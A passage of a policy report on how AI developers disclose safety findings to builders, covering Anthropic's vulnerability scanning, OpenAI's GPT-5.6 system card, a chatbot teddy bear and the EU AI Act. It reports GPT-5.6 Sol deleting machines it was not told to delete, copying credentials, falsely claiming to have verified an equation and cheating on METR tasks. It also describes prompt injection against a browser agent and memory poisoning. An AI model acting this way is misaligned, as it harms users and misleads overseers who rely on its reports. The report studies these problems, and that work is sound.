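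This saves Anthropic time but makes more work for the maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports about curl, a widely used data transfer tool, from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner. The curl project had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but low-severity. It hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

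Claude may also overstate the severity of its findings. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide, because maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical.

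VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch between the ledger and the headline count in September. VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws is too harsh, because maintainers had never heard of most of those flaws. But VulnCheck is right that delay is risky. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and if other researchers can find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue, attackers can too.

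VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally be the result of maintainers fixing the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project.

Companies patched their own code much faster than the open-source effort did. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as the open-source effort had patched by November. These flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix, but the difference suggests that many organisations need people to write and check patches more than they need the strongest model.

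### Who should count as a defender

The case for restricted access is that it gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If Microsoft or the Linux community repairs a flaw before then, those models can't exploit it on an updated machine. Small companies benefit from these repairs even if they have never heard of Glasswing.

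But they have to install the updates. Mythos Preview can also turn a known flaw into an exploit, and a published patch helps attackers work out what the flaw was. A small company that takes a month to update could therefore be in more danger after a patch is published than before. It also can't use the restricted model to search its own code, which JPMorganChase could do from the start. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had chosen about 200 organisations. OpenAI has tried to widen access by offering subsidies to critical infrastructure, non-profits and open-source maintainers, although its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* doesn't guarantee applicants either money or access to a model.

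Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the restrictions are justified. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The UK institute's results support Anthropic on attacks, but are weaker evidence on whether Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in real software. Anthropic has published digital fingerprints of undisclosed findings so that outsiders can later check that it had them, but outsiders can't tell how much the findings matter until they are disclosed.

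The developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. All three sell or supply security tools, so they may be deciding whether a potential competitor can use their best models. Google takes Fairwind applications through its Cloud account teams, which makes applying awkward for a hospital that uses another company's cloud. A developer probably has to choose the first users itself, since it knows before anyone else what a new model can do. It could then let an outside body hear appeals from organisations it rejects.

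## What a company using GPT-5.6 through the API was told

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to all its API customers on 9 July 2026, in three sizes: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. In the system card published that day, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, working as a coding agent, went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 had. Anyone about to give the model access to files or servers would want to know this, but it appeared in only some of the documents they might read.

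### The test and the finding

OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5 and Sol, using an earlier version of the simulation it later ran on GPT-6 Astra. Sol took severity 3 actions, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol.

OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Its September card for Astra lists a rate of 0.135% for Sol, or about one task in 740, from a different sample of staff tasks. If a company's work resembled OpenAI's and its agents ran 10,000 tasks a day, it would see 13 or 14 such actions daily.

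In one of the card's examples, an employee authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another, Sol copied login credentials from one machine to another to restart a failed job. It also wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it knew it hadn't.

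OpenAI attributes this to Sol being too eager to finish and assuming it may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly responsible, and noticed that the problem could be worse when the system prompt stressed persistence. These details are probably the most useful part of the finding for builders, who choose the reasoning setting and write the system prompt. OpenAI also advises users to supervise the coding agent's work, particularly on long tasks.

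### The launch posts, the guide and the cloud catalogue

OpenAI published the finding in the preview version of the card, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the model. In both versions, it is in the first point of the summary, but that point opens with cybersecurity, so a builder with no interest in hacking might skip it. Some outsiders noticed it, including thezvi, who wrote in *GPT-5.6* that Sol was too willing to override users' restrictions and had "a lying problem", and credited Micah Carroll of OpenAI with drawing attention to the coding results.

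OpenAI left the finding out of both announcements. The safety passages in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) and *GPT‑5.6* (9 July 2026) are about people misusing the model for hacking or biological weapons, and readers have to follow a link to the card for anything else. The July post also quotes the president of Cursor, a coding-tool company, praising the model's persistence, which OpenAI suspected of causing some of the overreach.

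API developers are more likely to work from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide to setting up and prompting the model. In early September, the guide said that GPT-5.6 "can be proactive and persistent" in tasks with several steps, and told developers to define what each request authorises. It included a short policy to copy, which the bank could adapt for its agent in an afternoon. The policy lets the model inspect and diagnose freely, and make local changes when the user has asked for changes. The model must ask before it deletes anything, buys anything, writes to an outside system or substantially expands the task.

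The guide doesn't mention that GPT-5.6 oversteps more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer moving from the older model has no reason to tighten the agent's permissions. It discusses reasoning effort in terms of quality, speed and cost, but omits the suspicion about the highest settings that appears in the card. It also recommends shorter prompts, and warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make the model seek approval for harmless steps. This advice suits many products, but a developer who hasn't read the card could cut the instructions that kept the agent from overstepping. OpenAI tells developers to rerun their tests after each cut, which helps if those tests check for forbidden actions as well as whether the task was completed.

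The guide had some advice of this kind from the start. In an early version quoted by a Hacker News commenter, an item about how well the model infers what users want told developers to state "approval boundaries" explicitly.

Companies that buy the model through Microsoft's cloud were told less. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *gpt-5.6-sol*, recommends the model for "autonomous task execution", among other uses, and gives no warning about overreach. Under out-of-scope uses, it has only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft warned customers in the same catalogue that Grok 4 was less aligned than other models, so it evidently can publish such warnings when it has them. Microsoft's *gpt-5.6-luna* describes Luna, the smallest of the three models, as OpenAI's "most capable frontier model", the same words used in the entry for Sol.

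Microsoft also left the finding out of its launch announcement for cloud customers. It later revised the announcement to include OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July but added no warning, although users had by then publicly complained about deleted files. People who use GPT-5.6 inside Microsoft 365 Copilot may not know which version they have. According to Office Watch's *GPT 5.6 Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they see labels such as "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper" instead of Sol, Terra and Luna.

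OpenAI may have told some customers more by email or through account staff, which would leave no public trace.

### The deleted files

Soon after the release, the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted his entire production database. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, OpenAI confirmed that the model could delete files by accident but called such incidents rare.

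Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who gave an explanation on 16 July after the company investigated a handful of reports. Most involved Codex running with full access to the computer, outside a sandbox and without Auto-review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting for the user's home folder location, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This explains what happened to Shumer's files better than what happened to Lemos's database.

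eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* connects the deletions to the warning in the card. The connection is plausible but loose. The card is mostly about an agent that goes further than the user wanted, while Sottiaux describes a slip in an otherwise ordinary task. OpenAI does mention carelessness with destructive actions in the card, though, and its advice to supervise the agent would have been good advice in either case. Someone who had read only the launch post wouldn't have seen it.

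OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer permission modes, adding safeguards and promising a post-mortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Codex's permission modes don't protect a company that runs the model in its own agent software, so such a company needs its own sandbox and backups. When OpenAI added new prompt injection results to the online card on 3 August, it didn't change the wording of the finding on overreach.

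### Overwrites, confirmations and cheating

Two other tests in the card address the same risk. In the overwrite test, OpenAI puts a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checks whether they survive while the agent works on a task. The confirmation test checks whether agents that operate a computer ask the user for confirmation at the right moments. A perfect score on either test is 1.

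| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting the user's data | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Confirmation, financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation, high-stakes messages | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation, general | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

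Sol failed to protect the data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Luna failed in 27%, so a company that switches from GPT-5.5 to Luna to save money gets a model that failed more than twice as often on this test. The cases are deliberately difficult, and failure rates in ordinary work should be much lower.

Prompting may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, and it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. A builder could restore those instructions and see whether its agent does better.

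Builders can put their own confirmation policy in the developer message, the standing instructions they send with each request. OpenAI trains the model to follow this policy alongside its own rules for high-risk actions. The bank should plan for worse results than the July scores, which look excellent. In the adversarial office tasks that OpenAI published with Astra in September, Sol made an unauthorised transaction in 7.4% of runs even with a confirmation policy, though the two tests differ in difficulty and design.

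METR (2026) found another kind of overreach when it tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

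The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers none of the three results robust. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

If a coding agent can access the tests that check its work, passing them is weaker evidence that the work is correct, so a builder should keep those tests where the agent can't reach them. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a builder could see a higher or lower rate of cheating than METR did.

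METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR said it would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. Two months later, Astra showed much less of it and was also better at controlling what its reasoning revealed.

### From ChatGPT's traffic to a builder's

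Few of the numbers in the card describe what a builder's customers will experience. OpenAI tests the model for forbidden content without system-level safeguards, using difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. On long conversations about self-harm, Sol scored 0.856 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.977. The lower score gives a company that offers emotional support a good reason to test further, but under these test conditions it doesn't mean that one reply in seven would break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use.

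OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allow it to use their data, excluded those with images or audio, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. But a builder adds its own instructions, tools and users, which can even reverse a result. OpenAI forecast that in ChatGPT, Sol would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but in OpenAI's coding work, Sol seriously misbehaved more often than its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that the coding results don't directly measure safety outside the company.

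OpenAI forecasts, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns would break its harassment policy. A company with a million turns a month could expect about 86 violations, but only if its users behave like ChatGPT's.

As an invented example, suppose 2% of ChatGPT turns come from hostile conversations, and the model breaks the policy 400 times per 100,000 turns in those conversations and 0.6 times per 100,000 in all others. Together these figures give the published average, since 2% of 400 is 8 and 98% of 0.6 is about 0.6. The table applies the same two rates to other mixes of users to show how much the mix matters.

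| A million turns from | Hostile turns | Violations in hostile turns | Violations in other turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like ChatGPT's | 20,000 (2%) | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| The bank's customers | 2,000 (0.2%) | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A role-play app with many insults | 200,000 (20%) | 800 | 5 | 805 |

The model is identical in all three rows. In practice, the two rates would also change, because the bank's instructions might keep the model polite under provocation, while the role-play app's might encourage it to be rude. The forecast itself is also inexact. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the result with real traffic, the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in rare categories.

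The bank therefore has to measure both its share of hostile conversations and how the model behaves in them. Grading random turns would be inefficient because, at 14 violations per million, a sample of 10,000 turns would probably contain none. Even then, the true rate could be as high as about 300 per million. The bank would do better to grade every conversation that looks hostile, plus a smaller random sample to catch any it missed.

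The bank is probably more worried about unwanted actions than about harassment, and those need a different measurement. It could replay old tasks through both models, using test accounts, and count the actions nobody asked for. Toloka, which sells evaluations and so has an interest in finding problems, ran a similar comparison with identical tasks and matched reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 made exact duplicate tool calls more often than GPT-5.5, by 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and left extra records more often, by 2.6 to 4.3 points. A duplicate call is harmless when the agent is looking up a balance, but much riskier when it is sending a payment.

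### What the other developers provide

Anthropic, Google and xAI also give API customers most of their safety information through cards, and all three have gaps on prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't name the settings in which Opus 5.5 did worse, Google leaves the details on Gemini 4 Argon to its long safety report, and xAI's card for Grok 4.6 has no prompt injection result. The bank would learn the most about a model's weaknesses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. OpenAI's guide also includes a policy that a developer can paste into a product.

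### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have good reasons to withhold some findings, most clearly when the details would help attackers. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the exact wording of its safety policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live feedback from its classifiers. With this help, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. Publishing the same material would have been reckless, because a universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

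Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may train on the questions. A full account of a model's failures could show competitors how its developer trains and monitors it. Anthropic has cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for the redactions in its risk reports.

OpenAI had already published the overreach finding in the card, so none of this explains why it is missing from the guide. More likely, people write a launch post to sell a model and a guide to get it working, and nobody has the job of adding safety findings from the card to either one. OpenAI could have added a sentence to the guide, with a link to the relevant part of the card, with very little effort.

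Secrecy better explains what the card leaves out, such as a breakdown of the severe cases by tool and type of prompt. One reply is that developers could share such details in confidence, as OpenAI did with METR. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, information about internal incidents and a version of Sol without its guardrails. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and reasonable for them to check a report for trade secrets.

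Under the arrangement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and the company had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Confidentiality would be harder to maintain with builders. Microsoft says more than 100,000 organisations build on its AI platform alone, and a secret shared that widely would soon get out. If OpenAI told only its largest customers, small companies, which can least afford their own testing, would still know the least. For some findings, a developer could keep its test questions private, run them against a builder's finished agent and send back only the results. The builder would learn about its own product, but the developer would need staff to run the tests,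 and the builder would have to give them access to the agent.

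## A talking toy and thirty AI agents built on these models

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. When a child talks to it, its software sends the words to a language model and reads the reply aloud. In 2025 that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, unless the owner picked another on a web page. FoloToy, which makes the bear, was a builder like the bank, and it had to get a general-purpose model to talk safely to small children.

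### An hour with a teddy bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the November 2025 edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its researchers bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One couldn't stay online long enough to be worth testing. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

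Kumma, running on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When asked about sex or drugs, it tended to give a little information and change the subject in short exchanges, but it became sexually explicit in long ones. When a tester brought up a sexual term, the bear explained it, asked about the tester's preferences and raised sexual topics that nobody had mentioned.

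The bear also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but the testers had first switched it from GPT-4o to a model made by Mistral, a French company. Testing GPT-4o would not have caught this, so a toy maker that lets owners switch models has to test the toy with each one.

The researchers admit that a child is unlikely to ask the questions the way they did. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, so the transcripts show what Kumma could say but not how often it would say it. For a children's toy, the possibility alone is probably enough reason for concern.

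Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model, did much better than the bear and kept to its limits even in long conversations. It would talk about Norse warriors but not about their weapons. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but the researchers couldn't establish which model the rocket used. If it was one of OpenAI's, most of the difference between the rocket and the bear came from what the toy makers had added.

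### Which link failed

OpenAI told the researchers that its usage policies require companies to "keep minors safe" and forbid them to expose minors to sexual or violent content. It also confirmed that children under 13 may not use any of its models. A talking teddy bear seems incompatible with that age limit, although FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma.

OpenAI also said that it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether toy companies used those tools or were required to. Their account of OpenAI's reply doesn't mention any test of GPT-4o with young children or inside a toy.

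OpenAI already knew about the weakness that mattered most. In August 2025, it said publicly that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. Three months later, the researchers found the same pattern in the bear.

So a lack of information doesn't explain the failure very well. A toy maker that had read OpenAI's statement would have known to hold a long conversation with its product before selling it. The public evidence doesn't show whether FoloToy missed the statement or saw it and did nothing. If anyone tested the finished bear, they didn't test it well enough, because one afternoon of testing by an employee could have turned up what PIRG found.

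OpenAI's monitoring failed too, or at least led to no public action until an outsider published the transcripts. A day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Combs (2025) writes that FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit. By December it was on sale again, and PIRG reported that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics.

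FoloToy therefore took a few weeks to fix the faults PIRG had reported, which suggests that it could have fixed them before selling the toy. Other toy makers know that OpenAI will cut off a company whose toy embarrasses it, but they don't know what a toy has to do to be acceptable, because OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension.

### Thirty agents and their safety records

Kumma could be an unusually careless product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view of what builders publish about safety, covering 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

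The researchers started with 95 candidates suggested by language models, then applied their own criteria. An agent had to do most of a task by itself, work towards complex goals, change things in its environment and cope with vague instructions. It also needed a large audience or an important company behind it, and it had to be a public, general-purpose product that customers could use without writing software. The bank's agent wouldn't have qualified for the Index because it was built for a single field.

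Seven of the researchers then used public documents, websites and demonstrations to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. They ran no safety tests. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Most of the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The paper says "almost all" in one place, which seems slightly too strong because the Chinese developers in the sample run their own models. Nine agents let the customer choose between models from different developers, so a company could change its agent's model without changing anything else.

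Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The table shows how many of them the researchers had to leave empty.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
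| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) All four come from companies that train their own models, so by this count, no company in the sample that built on another company's model had published a system card for its agent.

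The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that only four of those had a published safety evaluation of their own.

A company that leaves a field empty may still have tested its agent thoroughly and may show the results only to customers who sign a contract. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Business vendors also tend to treat safety as data protection, and many hold certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company looks after its customers' data. The bank would want to see that certificate, but an agent that stores data securely can still send a payment to the wrong person.

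An earlier edition of the Index covered 67 systems. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* reports that 13 of the developers described their safety policies and five provided safety evaluations. Comparing the two editions can't establish a trend, because the newer one concentrates on larger and more prominent products. If anything, that should have made the newer results look better, since big companies have more staff to write safety policies and evaluations.

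### Tools, memory and permissions

Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers can get false assurance if a builder relies on the model developer's extensive safety tests instead of publishing or running its own. The developer tested the model with its own tools and a particular history and permissions, and the builder changes all three.

Tools let a model act on a mistake, and they also feed it text that the developer never saw. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, reads whatever web pages its user's task requires. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious text on a page could work as a command to the agent, and that a specially written web address could extract data from services the user had connected. When a system card reports a low rate of successful prompt injection, the developer chose the tools that were attacked in the test. The bank's agent might read scanned letters through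 software that handles hidden text differently, which the published rate wouldn't cover.

Miko 3, the third toy that PIRG tested, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game meant for people aged 17 and over. It then talked about the game, even with the user's age set to five. The model had answered reasonably given the words it received, so a test that sent it typed questions would not have found the fault.

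Memory affects how far a conversation can drift. In its ordinary mode, Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but gave a long conversation little chance to weaken its limits. Kumma kept track of what the tester had said and built on it. For the bank, the danger could last much longer than one conversation. Suppose its agent saves notes about each customer, and in March a fraudster persuades it to record that a customer has approved large transfers by phone. In June the agent reads the note and treats it as fact. A test that starts with an empty memory can't reveal this problem.

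Permissions determine how much harm a mistake does. As an invented example, suppose the bank's agent handles 50,000 requests a day and picks the wrong account in one of every 5,000, or ten a day. If the agent can only draft replies for staff to check, most of those mistakes will waste a little time. If it can block cards, ten people a day may be unable to pay for their shopping. If the bank then makes the agent ask customers to confirm the account, and they notice nine mistakes out of ten, one a day remains. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so its system card would be the same.

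Builders and their customers can change permissions with a few clicks. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to run automatically when a record changes, without anyone approving its actions. HubSpot can't foresee every such arrangement, and the customer can't examine the OpenAI model underneath. This leaves each company with only part of what it would need to judge the agent. (Which of them the law holds responsible is a separate matter.)

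System cards are still useful to builders, though bad results carry over to a product better than good ones do. If a model often obeys hidden instructions in its developer's tests, it will probably obey some in the bank's product too, unless the bank adds something to stop it. A good result shows only that the attacks in the test mostly failed. The bank can therefore use the card to reject a model or decide what to test first, but not to establish that its agent is ready.

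Staufer and colleagues point out one advantage of the dependence on a few models. Evaluators can learn something about most of the agents on the market by concentrating on those models. But a safety regression in one of them can also reach many products at once, including those whose makers have changed nothing.

### What builders know and what they test

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models and surveyed 86, asking what they worry about and what they do about it. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, by what had gone wrong.

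The survey asked the developers about eight dangers, including leaked data, offensive answers and deliberate misuse, and at least 78% of respondents rated each one very or extremely important. They gave the lowest average rating to irresponsible or unintended use, such as relying on a product for something its maker never meant it to do. Such use played a part in 31% of the incidents in the database. Kumma's makers might also have given it too little weight, since a child who asks a teddy bear about sex isn't using it as intended.

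Of the 16 interviewees, 14 said they tested the safety of their models, but the tests varied widely. One developer picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Others combined automatic scores with human review. Half of the interviewees said they relied to some extent on the model's supplier to have followed good safety practice.

Only five interviewees described studying information about a model's safety before using it. This may be an undercount, because the researchers asked open questions and a developer who reads every model card might not have mentioned it. The survey's questions about safety practices covered only those that at least half the interviewees had brought up, so the larger sample gives no figure for reading documentation.

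In the survey, a shortage of staff and poor documentation tied for the highest average score among obstacles to safety work. More than four in five respondents agreed that each was a problem, and nearly three quarters also reported too little money or time. In the interviews, one developer said no metric could show whether a model was safe enough. Another said the public benchmarks often didn't match the project's tasks.

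The bank would recognize these complaints, but it could hire a safety specialist. A small toy company may not have one, and a long system card won't help much if nobody there can interpret it.

The study is less informative about API customers because most of the interviewees came through Hugging Face, where developers download models and often train them further. Someone who rents a model through an API usually has less control over it and gets different documents. Both groups are probably short of time and expertise, but the complaint about documentation may not apply to them equally.

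For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. They found no clear norms on who should document bias, risks that depend on the setting, or a model's intended uses. Without such norms, a model's maker can leave out a risk because it depends on the product, and a company building on the model can assume the risk isn't serious because it isn't documented.

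### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have worse documentation in several respects. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Its figures cover only open-weight models, so they can't be used to judge the documentation that comes with Claude, GPT or Gemini through an API.

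| What came with the model | Models, of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Information specifically about safety | 376 |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 |

The count of 376 includes cards that mention safety without reporting a test. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contained only a general warning, for example that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't explain how anyone had tested the model or under what conditions its protections failed. Such a warning is of little use to a builder because it applies to nearly every language model.

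Many cards also omit where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train one model on another's output, and the new model may pick up the older one's refusal habits and faults. Further training can change the behaviour again, so a builder that retrains an open model can't rely on the original safety results. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some retrained models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content.

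The Kumma case would also have gone differently with an open-weight model. OpenAI could cut FoloToy off from GPT-4o because the bear reached the model through OpenAI's servers. If FoloToy had downloaded a model and run it on its own machines, the model's developer would probably have had no practical way to notice the problem or switch the toy off. The developer's usage policy might not have carried much legal weight either. Most of the 500 models have permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and Chae and colleagues argue that these licences can override a separate acceptable-use policy.

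### Whether better information would change what builders do

If builders complain about poor documentation, better documentation might lead to safer products, and some evidence supports this. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) say in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* that people choosing an AI system commonly rely on published results instead of running their own evaluations. They state this as background and didn't measure it, but if it is right, a missing result on a system card can mislead many people.

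Some evidence also suggests that many builders don't use the safety information they already have. OpenAI had published both its rules on minors and its warning about long conversations before PIRG tested Kumma, and neither kept the bear from talking about sex. Few of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described reading up on a model first. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a Hugging Face model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and governance. This is only weak evidence that builders ignore the cards, because they may choose a model for its price or speed and still read the card carefully afterwards. But it does suggest that model developers gain few users by writing better cards.

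Developers indicated in interviews with Reuel and colleagues that they often give low priority to disclosures on subjects such as training data and costs, unless the disclosures help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. A large customer like the bank could change that for safety results by asking for them before it signs a contract, but FoloToy probably couldn't.

FoloToy acted quickly once PIRG had published transcripts of FoloToy's bear saying unacceptable things. The transcripts were much harder to ignore than a general warning about language models. But FoloToy also lost access to OpenAI's models the next day, so it is unclear whether the transcripts alone would have been enough.

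Builders' needs probably depend on their safety and security expertise. A bank with security engineers could use more detailed system cards straight away, for instance to decide which attacks to try on its agent. A company with no safety staff would benefit more from a short list of tests to run on the finished product. Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of concrete steps for each stage of development, because developers have found existing ethics checklists hard to use. For a talking toy, one item could be an hour-long conversation that drifts towards subjects unfit for children. OpenAI could ask for the transcript before letting a company use one of its models in a teddy bear.

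## What the law requires developers to pass on

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on their models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. But the list of required information leaves out almost everything that safety teams find out.

### Two lists in the AI Act

The Act sets separate duties for those who make models and those who make products built on them. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that developers must share information because builders need to understand a model, both to put it into their products and to meet their own legal obligations.

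Article 53(1) therefore requires developers to prepare two sets of documents. They must give the first to national regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on request. They must make the second available to builders without waiting for a regulator to ask.

Under the text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation for authorities must cover the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". The paragraph on builders doesn't include those words, but requires that builders get enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, including, "at a minimum", the items in Annex XII.

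There are eleven items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Eight describe the model in general terms:

- its intended tasks and the kinds of system it suits
- the acceptable use policies
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how it works with outside hardware or software
- the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type and format of inputs and outputs
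- the licence.

The other three cover the technical means of integrating the model, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and "information on the data used for training, testing and validation". Only this last item mentions testing, and it concerns the data, not the model's scores. Nothing in the annex covers dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, jailbreaks or prompt injection.

Annex XI, which lists what developers must document for the authorities, has a second section for models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the most capable models, and presumes that it applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, "including evaluation results", and their arrangements for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", such as red-teaming. The Act requires these test results only for the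 authorities.

A builder could still argue that the developer owes it more. Annex XII is a minimum, and developers must also give builders a good understanding of the model's limitations. GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to overstep its instructions is a limitation in the ordinary sense, and a company can't understand the model well without knowing about it. That seems the better reading of the law. But the paragraph that sets out this duty also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a developer could cite those protections to justify withholding the information.

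Developers of open-weight models may not have to give any documentation to the companies that build on them. The Act exempts a model from both documentation duties if it has a free and open-source licence and its developer publishes the weights and some basic information, unless the model carries systemic risk.

### The code of practice

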